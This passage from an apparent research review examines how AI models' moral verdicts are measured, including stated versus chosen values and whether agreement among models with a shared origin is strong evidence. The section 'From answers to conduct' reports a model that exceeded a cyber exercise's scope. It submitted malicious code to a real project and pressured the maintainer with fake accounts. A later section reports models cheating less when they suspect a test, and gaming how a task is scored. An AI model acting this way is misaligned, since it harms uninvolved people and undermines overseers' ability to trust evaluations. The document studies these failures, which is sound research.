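### Averaging over wordings and reporting the spread

Researchers can reduce the influence of any single wording by asking each question in several versions that should all get the same verdict. For yes-or-no questions, the most important pair reverses the meaning of "yes", for example by asking whether Ruth acted wrongly and, in a separate conversation, whether what she did was acceptable. Huang combines the answers to such pairs as follows:

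stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

format bias = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the share of runs in which the model condemns Ruth when "yes" condemns her, and p₂ is the share when "no" does. A model that condemns her in 70% of runs when "yes" condemns her and 90% when "no" does has a stance of 0.6 and a bias of −0.2. A model that always answers "no" has a stance of 0 and a bias of −1. Both numbers are needed because stance alone would make this second model look undecided.

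Also changing the order and labels of the options gives eight versions of each question (2 × 2 × 2). A researcher calculating the margin of error should count these as one case, because eight versions of 20 dilemmas cover only 20 dilemmas. Versions that add evidence, such as Ruth's earlier broken promises, don't belong in the average, because they test whether the models respond to new facts in the same way.

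The researcher can then calculate agreement for each version and report the average and the range, for instance an average of 74% and a range of 66% to 81% across the eight versions. A study with only one version could have reported any of the eight figures. Running one version eight times would show how much of the range is random variation.

Researchers can also compare model A's verdict on one version of a case with model B's verdict on another. Suppose the models match on 80% of cases when they receive the same version and on 70% when they receive different ones. The extra ten points of agreement depend on both models reacting to the same wording. If each model matches its own verdicts across versions only 72% of the time, 70% is close to the most agreement we could expect between them, and most of the remaining disagreement comes from the models' sensitivity to wording.

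## Do models choose as their stated values suggest?

A model's *stated values* are the ones it endorses when a researcher asks about them in general terms. Its *chosen values* are the priorities a researcher infers from its choices in concrete cases. The two can differ, just as Ruth may say that promises matter to her and still go to the beach. Models with the same stated values may therefore still choose differently.

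### Ten models with nearly the same profile

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of values in ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. It used the ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

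The models stated their values by filling in a standard questionnaire, which briefly describes 40 people and asks how much each one is "like me" on a scale from 1 to 6. To measure chosen values, Huang and colleagues collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten actions for every post, one for each value. The researchers divided each post's 20 actions into five questions with four options each, which made 15,000 questions in total.

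In one post, a mother complains that her son's father is taking the three-year-old to play on a bouncy castle at his new partner's house without consulting her. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about their co-parenting agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy himself, or remind the father of the family traditions they had agreed to uphold.

A model's *value profile* here is a list of ten numbers showing how often it picked the action written for each value. Huang and colleagues compared profiles using Pearson's correlation, which was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models. The models' questionnaire answers were also similar, correlating above 0.85 for every pair without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an average correlation of 0.70 with the others. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 across the two measures.

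However, the questionnaire answers predicted choices poorly. Stated and chosen value profiles correlated at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The models could usually tell which action expressed which value. When the researchers named a value, four of the models picked the matching action 88.7% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the result a "knowledge-action gap".

The size of the gap is uncertain because each correlation is calculated from only ten values. If we treat those ten as a sample of all possible values, the 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79, and the one around 0.41 is almost as wide. The figures therefore don't show that models are less consistent than people.

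### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves open

Two models can have identical value profiles and disagree on every case. Suppose Paul wants Ruth's help with his move on the day she had set aside to write her novel, and Ruth's sister wants her to babysit on the evening of Ruth's pottery class. Helping expresses benevolence, and keeping to her own plans expresses self-direction. If one model says Ruth should help only Paul and another says she should help only her sister, the models disagree on both cases, but each has chosen benevolence once and self-direction once.

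| | Paul's move | Her sister's request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Help (benevolence) | Go to the class (self-direction) |
| Model B | Write (self-direction) | Babysit (benevolence) |

Each model picks benevolence once and self-direction once, so both profiles are 50% benevolence, 50% self-direction and 0% for the other eight values. The profiles have a correlation of 1, even though the models never give the same advice.

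A less extreme example is closer to the real test. Suppose two models each choose independently at random in every question, and both have the same chances of picking the four actions, 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. After 15,000 questions their profiles will be almost identical, but they will have picked the same action only about 35% of the time (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01). Real models surely agree more often than that, since they respond to the details of each post. But a correlation between profiles doesn't show how much more, and Huang and colleagues do not distinguish between having similar profiles and making the same choices. They published their raw results, so other researchers could count how often each pair of models chose the same action.

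The study should also have adjusted its contrast between models and people for the number of questions each answered. Each person answered about 107 scenario questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000 (Grok 4 answered a tenth of them). Huang and colleagues chose 107 because each value appears in four out of ten questions, so each person sees it about 43 times. That is enough to estimate how often a person picks the value to within 15 percentage points, which is adequate for an average over many people but imprecise for comparing two individuals.

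If a judge picks a value 10% of the time, the standard error of that share is about 2.9 percentage points after a person's 107 answers and 0.24 points after a model's 15,000. If the true shares of the ten values have a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected correlation between two people with exactly the same values would be about 0.75, compared with more than 0.99 for two such models. People are also less consistent than models, giving the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4% of the time. Noise on this scale would rarely produce a correlation as low as −0.79, so people probably do differ more than models, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

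A third result in the study raises a doubt about what the profiles measure. When Huang and colleagues averaged the 47 people whose answers they kept, the human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99, so the near-perfect figure is not unique to models. One explanation, again an inference, is that the options themselves push everyone in the same direction. An action written to express power or tradition may sound overbearing or odd in most situations, as reminding an ex-partner of family traditions does in the bouncy castle case. A judge who picked the most sensible action each time, without considering values, would then avoid power and tradition too.

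GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote all of these options, and both were among the ten models tested. Huang and colleagues checked whether four models preferred one writer's actions to the other's and found no systematic preference. That rules out a simple bias towards one writer, but both writers could still have written weak actions for the same values. A researcher could test this by asking people to rate how sensible each action is without thinking about values. If those ratings reproduced the profile, the profile would be weak evidence of what models care about.

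### Letting models answer "it depends"

The size of the gap also depends on whether models may abstain. *Mind the Gap* compared its 24 models' stated and chosen rankings of the 16 LitmusValues, using three combinations of answer options:

| Questions about values in general | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models |
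| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Much higher for most models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the general questions raised the correlation between its stated ranking and its choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Neutral answers did not count, so the stated ranking reflected only comparisons where the model picked a side. Those firmer preferences predicted its choices better than forced answers did.

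The low correlations in the last row are harder to interpret. Many models answered most of the dilemmas neutrally, and the study excluded a model only if more than 99% of its answers were neutral. A ranking of 16 values could therefore be based on as few as about 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas, which is too few for a reliable order. Dropping neutral answers can also hide consistency, as when a model answers "it depends" both about honesty and loyalty in general and about a dilemma where they conflict.

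The choice of protocol also affected comparisons between models. Among 16 models with published capability scores, more capable models had higher correlations in the middle condition (rho = 0.58), but there was no clear relationship in the other two. Someone who ran only the middle condition could conclude that models live up to their stated values better as they become more capable.

The researchers also tried to close the gap by including each model's stated ranking in its instructions before it judged the dilemmas. This helped a few models, including Ministral 3B, but lowered the correlation for many others, and the Claude models consistently did worse. A model given a ranking still has to decide which values a dilemma involves and how strongly.

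### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared a model's answers to a general question with its choices in a few concrete situations. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters, and asked the model each one in ten paraphrases. They then asked it to choose between two options in related situations, changing one detail at a time. If a model endorsed a principle in 90% of the paraphrases but chose accordingly in only 50% of the situations, its deviation was 0.4.

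The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues conclude that a minor change in a prompt can often reverse a model's preferred choice, whatever the subject.

Some of their examples don't show a real conflict, though. One general question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the related situations, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by swerving into one other person or, in another version, two. A model that answers yes to the general question but would swerve into one person and not two hasn't contradicted itself, because the question was about sacrificing one. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The model then has to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer, with no neutral option, so it can't decline to assume a gender.

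*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) avoided part of this problem by asking models about the same situation twice. For each request for advice, a model first marked each of Schwartz's ten values as one to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally in its reply. In a separate task, it wrote the reply, and another model judged which values the reply encouraged or discouraged. On a scale where 1 means the reply matched the model's stated values perfectly, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, a small Llama model and a small Qwen model scored between 0.44 and 0.48. Random labels would have scored about 0.3.

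Asking a model to reason through four steps before replying lowered the score by about 0.04 for three of the four models and raised it by 0.02 for Gemini. The values of achievement, power and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its reply, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over to the reply.

These scores probably exaggerate the gap. The judging model agreed only moderately well with people (kappa of about 0.62), and its errors would usually look like departures from stated values. Rakshit and colleagues also scored a value as neutral if the reply did not mention it. A model that marked eight values as worth encouraging could hardly fit all eight into short advice, and each omission would lower its score even if the reply contradicted none of them.

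### From answers to conduct

A model that chooses an option in a questionnaire is still answering a question. AI models now also carry out long tasks in which they run programs, send messages and change files, and they may do so without anyone asking them for a moral judgment.

The clearest example of a gap between judgment and conduct comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise, and left the internet connection on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting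 incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much this belief mattered by replaying the incident without internet access. They paused the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of the work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

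With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replay on seven models, leaving out GPT-6 Astra because it so often treated the situation as simulated. Six models frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said this would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed clear evidence of a gap.

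The gap may arise partly because asking a model about harm prompts it to consider harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the question that the researchers asked separately may never have come up.

Poor reasoning also contributed. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. They describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", but had too little information about the model's training to establish its cause.

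They then built 100 other simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
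| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Asking these models whether it is wrong to attack an uninvolved programmer would probably get the same answer from all of them, but their attack rates ranged from 0% to 60%. The two models at 0% had different stated reasons for not attacking, one moral and the other practical. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models held back mainly by obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier.

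All of these runs took place in cybersecurity exercises with the usual safeguards against misuse switched off, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. But broader evidence also suggests that models' descriptions of themselves are a weak guide to their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' answers to a new questionnaire about habits typical of AI models, such as refusing too often, with people's ratings of 2,500 open-ended replies. The average correlation was 0.09, though it was 0.40 for verbosity. These habits are mostly matters of style, not morality, but they should be easier for a model to report than its priorities in a dilemma.

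### When models suspect a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this may change what they do. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at noticing tests. The team found these suspicions by reading the models' written reasoning, which may become less dependable. Based on tests of models before release, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

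Noticing a test matters only if it affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse as a result, or by how much.

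A small experiment gives one answer. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat on a task, and in some runs added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
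| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line also doubled the measured difference between the models, from 23 to 46 percentage points. Test awareness can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as the results for each one. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

The distortion could make the gap between a model's statements and its conduct look smaller or larger than it is. A model that suspects a test of its values may behave as it thinks it should, which hides the gap. One that decides its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would otherwise avoid, because nobody seems to be at risk, and this exaggerates the gap. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the 100 exercises that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to a real programmer. Adding realism reduces the problem, but a 40-item questionnaire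 or a trolley problem will always look like a test. Researchers can at least repeat some cases with and without a line like peralice's, and report agreement between models for each version.

### Do models depart from their values in the same way?

Two models that both endorse honesty may depart from it equally often but in different cases, just as two models with the same score against a reference answer can get different cases wrong. Knowing that two models state the same values and depart from them equally often is therefore not enough to predict how often the models agree.

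The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that departures are largely shared, at least on average. If two models' chosen profiles are nearly identical and their stated profiles correlate at 0.85, the differences between stated and chosen profiles must also be similar. With both profiles on the same scale and a correlation of 0.32 between them, those differences correlate at about 0.89:

(1 + 0.85 − 2 × 0.32) / (2 − 2 × 0.32) = 0.89

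But the average person's profiles closely match the models' on both measures, at 0.91 for the questionnaire and 0.99 for the choices. So people on average must depart from their questionnaire answers in much the same way as models do. That could be a real human tendency that models have picked up, or a result of how the actions were written. The calculation also can't show whether the departures occur in the same cases, because it relies on profiles.

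Gu and colleagues' figures, by contrast, show no sign of a shared pattern. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average deviation, but across the 23 questions their deviations had a correlation of −0.31, so where one model departed more from its general answer, the other, if anything, departed less. GPT-4.1's average deviation was 0.62 on reciprocity and 0.24 on the moral questions, while Gemini's was 0.29 and 0.42. With only 23 questions, the negative correlation could easily be chance.

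*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. It measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates. When a model was shown the exact test questions, its predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at 0.24. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better (0.35). Models thus seem to describe AI assistants in general when asked about themselves, but more favourably. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

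How much the models' actual lapses overlapped varied widely by behaviour. The other models' average behaviour predicted the subjects on which a given model would give in to a user's objections, with a correlation of 0.67, although the models nearly always denied that they would give in. For gaming the way a task is scored, the correlation was 0.89, so models that made the same claims about themselves also tended to fail in the same situations. In one test of whether AI agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, the correlation was −0.09, so where one agent broke the rules did not help predict where another would.

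## What does agreement show when the models share an origin?

Suppose models from ten companies all condemn Ruth for going to the beach. If ten strangers had reached that verdict separately, we would have some reason to trust it, because they would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. But the models learned from much of the same text, and their companies tuned them in similar ways, so a mistake in the shared text or tuning could show up in all ten.

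### Where the agreement may come from

Models train on overlapping text. Patel and colleagues note that many companies probably draw on the same large collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl. If most of those pages condemn people who break promises, every model trained on them starts with that leaning, and tuning may not remove it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models, which score a model's answers during tuning, kept value biases from the models they were built on, although enough data about people's preferences could narrow the differences between reward models.

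Tuning is also similar across companies. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree". "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers to that request, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older US survey. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh also tested open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Their answers moved most towards the common ones during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. In the largest of these models, the share of answers matching the most common one rose from 23% to 54% at this stage.

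But the untuned models already leaned the same way. Given a short list of popular answers, they ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Tuning seems mainly to have fixed the models on answers that their training text had already made likely. Because any tree is a correct answer, these results are good evidence of shared habits, but they don't show how strong those habits are in moral cases.

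Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Parikh gives the example of a DeepSeek chat model that learned from the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model. If a company trained its model on a rival model's output, its model could pick up the rival's verdicts without anyone choosing them.

Finally, companies' guidelines include many of the same values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that companies train directly for honesty, and that this may affect how models judge dilemmas about loyalty. But it also finds that models from different companies weigh moral concerns in systematically different ways, so the common causes haven't made the models identical.

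### The effective number of judges

A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The effective number is n if the errors are independent (r = 0) and falls to 1 if all the judges always make the same mistakes (r = 1). The formula holds because averaging n independent judges divides the random variation by n, and correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1) × r.

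For ten models with a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more models would barely raise this number, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

Two studies applied the formula to AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence followed from another and used the majority view of 100 people as the answer key.

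| Study | Judges | Average r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts (10 judges) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Models from different companies still tended to make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In Kohli's study, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. People weren't fully independent either. Kohli estimated that ten people would count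 as about four to six independent judges, depending on the dataset.

Asking models to reason made their answers more alike. When Kohli had them reason step by step, r rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning on than with it off. If reasoning affects moral verdicts in the same way, then models agreeing more when they reason, as they may have in Madur's data, may add little evidence for the verdicts.

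A group's effective number measures how much independent information the group provides, but it doesn't predict the group's accuracy. The majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than that of the mixed group of eleven, which had a much higher effective number.

### Shared mistakes and hard questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both models got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random.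 On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These are matching rates, not correlations, so we can't use them as r in the formula.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Part of this gap is reasonable, since unsuitable applicants should do badly everywhere, but good applicants could also miss out if several models underrate them. Similarly, a person who asks several models for moral advice could get the same bad advice from all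 of them.

Models can also make the same mistakes because some questions are hard. Suppose two models get every easy yes-or-no question right and guess independently on the hard ones, which make up half the test. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.33 over the whole test. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data and allowed for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

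However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, this method counts the affected questions as hard and finds no excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation emerged as they added other companies' models. Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty from how divided 100 people were. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset.

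Forecasting raises a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. At the middle of that range, the three models count as about 1.2 independent judges. But forecasters who have nothing in common still face the same unpredictable events. Suppose two of them give unrelated probabilities that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happen. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, so a high correlation between forecasting errors isn't enough to show a shared origin.

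### No answer key for moral cases

To estimate r, a researcher has to know which verdicts are errors, and can't learn this from the agreement rate. Suppose two models give the same yes-or-no verdict on 82% of cases. Each might be right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, so that both are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%. Then r is 0 and the models count as two judges. But each might instead be right only half the time, with both right on 41% of cases and both wrong on 41%. Then r is 0.64 and they count as 1.2 judges.

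Contested moral cases have no answer key that everyone accepts. A researcher can use the majority verdict of a group of people as the key, but r then measures whether the models depart from that group in the same way, and the group may be wrong. Obvious cases have an accepted key, but models make too few errors on them to estimate r reliably. A third option is to take r from factual tasks and assume that models share moral mistakes to about the same degree. Nobody knows whether they do, so it is better to report a range. Ten models that agree about Ruth count as about 3.6 independent judges if r is 0.2, and about 1.2 if r is 0.8.

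### How alike are answers that can't be marked right or wrong?

Researchers can still ask whether models' answers are more alike than people's. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 real chatbot requests that had many possible good answers. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, with 50 answers per model to each request. The average text similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and text written by other models as possible causes, but tested neither.

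Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. We can't tell whether it is unusual, because neither study collected people's answers to the same requests. Parikh's one-word answers avoid the problem of similarity scores. In 18 of 20 categories, the most common answer was more dominant among models than among people.

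Some evidence also suggests that agreement is growing. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models and readers picked out from the same documents, and subtracted the overlap expected by chance. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. Models also came to agree more with readers, but no more than readers agree with each other.

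*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) comes closer to moral questions. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues gave ten scenarios to 23 models from six families and to 1,649 US adults. Each scenario involved a conflict between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings wants to resign after a bad day at work, and the AI can either talk through the user's finances first or just write the resignation letter. None of the 23 models put autonomy or helpfulness first overall, although 37% of people did. In a scenario about satire, 74% of people chose autonomy and most of the models did not.

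Mitic and colleagues calculate that the models' value profiles fill only about 2% of the space that people's profiles cover. This sounds more extreme than it is because the figure multiplies coverage across several dimensions. Five shares that add up to 100% can vary in four dimensions, and the models covered about 39% of the human range in each (0.39 to the fourth power is about 0.02). A group of 23 would also be expected to cover less space than a group of 1,649 even if both came from the same population.

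The trend over time is more relevant to a common cause. In five of the six families, newer versions gave less weight to autonomy than older ones, and in five, they gave more weight to equity. Competing companies may be responding to the same benchmarks, regulators or fear of bad publicity, but Mitic and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) found a similar narrowing when models wrote the moral of a story. The morals they wrote varied less between languages than those written by people, and the models favoured widely shared values such as benevolence over more contested ones such as power.

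### When models write or grade the test

Using models to write a test can increase apparent agreement. Models wrote the dilemmas or answer options for several studies of values, including LitmusValues. A model may make one option sound more sensible than the other without anyone noticing, and models with similar training will tend to prefer that option. Mitic and colleagues used Mistral Large to write 20 paraphrases of each scenario and excluded it from the models they tested. This kept it from judging its own text, but the tested models could still share its assumptions. A stronger check would compare agreement on human-written cases with agreement on model-written ones.

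Models that grade answers can have a similar effect, because a grader will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Suppose a grader gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and another model gets 30 wrong, including 15 that the grader also got wrong. If they gave the same wrong answer to 12 of those 15, the grader will mark 77 of the other model's answers correct (the 65 that both got right and the 12 shared mistakes) instead of 70. Kim and colleagues found that graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

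An answer key can have the same flaw. Kohli decided against using a newer test because its answer key came partly from the consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. A mistake that both models make would count as correct, so an estimate of r based on that key would probably be too low.

### Do different reasons make agreement stronger?

Models A and B both condemn Ruth, one because Paul suffered and the other because she had promised. Because the reasons differ, some people would give the models' agreement more weight and others less.

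The best-known argument for giving agreement more weight comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit argued that Kant's ethics, contractualism (which judges acts by principles nobody could reasonably reject) and rule consequentialism (which judges them by the rules that would have the best results) all support the same principles in their best versions. He said the defenders of these rival approaches have been climbing the same mountain on different sides. He worried that deep disagreement would give us reason to doubt that any moral principles are true, so he thought it was very important to show that the theories converge.

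A verdict supported by two separate reasons can still hold if one of them is mistaken, as the verdict on Ruth does if Paul turns out to have hired movers. If each reason is mistaken one time in five, and the mistakes are unrelated, both are mistaken only one time in 25. In the formula, the claim is that judges who use different reasons have a lower r. The theories in Parfit's own case are less like independent reports, because he revised them before arguing that they converge.

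Rawls's overlapping consensus also joins different premises to a shared conclusion, but Rawls used it to explain how a just society can remain stable when its citizens hold different religious and philosophical views. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens can each support the same political principles for their own reasons. Their support is then more durable than a truce, which lasts only while it suits both sides. Rawls did not offer the overlap as evidence that the principles are true. Someone who cites models' different reasons as support for a verdict therefore needs an argument like Parfit's. Rawls's account is more relevant to whether the models will continue to agree.

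A sceptic can reply that the models agree only because the test contains no case where their different reasons would lead to different verdicts, such as a broken promise that hurts nobody. If so, two different reasons may support each verdict in the test, but the models have not come to share a general view.

Another possibility is that tuning taught all the models the verdict and they attach different explanations to it. Ten explanations would then add no support for it, because the verdict has only one source. Even reasons that do decide the verdict can share a weak point. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a study of AI agents that share information, warns that different explanations may rely on the same unverified connection. For example, the reasons given by models A and B may both depend on Ruth having made Paul a firm promise.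 If she only said that she might come, she broke no promise and Paul had less reason to count on her, so both reasons become weaker.

The evidence so far suggests caution about counting different explanations as separate support. Machidon and colleagues found that leading models' reasons overlapped more than people's did, so the models may reason in fewer distinct ways than their wording suggests. In Kohli's study, having models write out their reasoning made their errors more correlated. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that five models broadly matched people's moral judgments of whistleblowers but saw the whistleblowers' motives as kinder and less hostile. The models may have reached similar judgments through different reasoning, or they may have learned the usual judgments without the view of motives that accompanies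 them in people.

Collecting reasons separately would help to distinguish these readings. A researcher could ask each model to list the considerations for and against what Ruth did, without asking for a verdict, and then give each list to a different group of people and ask them what verdict it supports. If both lists lead to "wrong", two arguments support that verdict. This wouldn't show that either argument is sound, or settle whether moral questions have true answers. If a list doesn't support the verdict that its model gives elsewhere, the model's explanation for that verdict was probably an afterthought. The lists would be more independent if the models shared little training text, though such models may be hard to find.

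The researcher should also try new cases, written after the models were trained. If the models keep agreeing where both reasons apply, their earlier agreement is less likely to have been luck or memory. Cases where only one reason applies, such as the harmless broken promise, are more informative. If the models' verdicts split in the way their stated reasons imply, they probably agreed earlier for different reasons. If both models condemn the breach and model A offers a new reason, it becomes more likely that they learned the verdict itself in training.

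Another possible explanation, closer to Parfit's, is that model A may condemn the harmless breach because it thinks everyone is better off when people follow a rule of keeping promises. To rule this out, the researcher could describe a community where nobody relies on casual promises and the rule does no good. If model A then excuses Ruth, its verdict does depend on welfare, and it had agreed with model B for a different reason from model B's.
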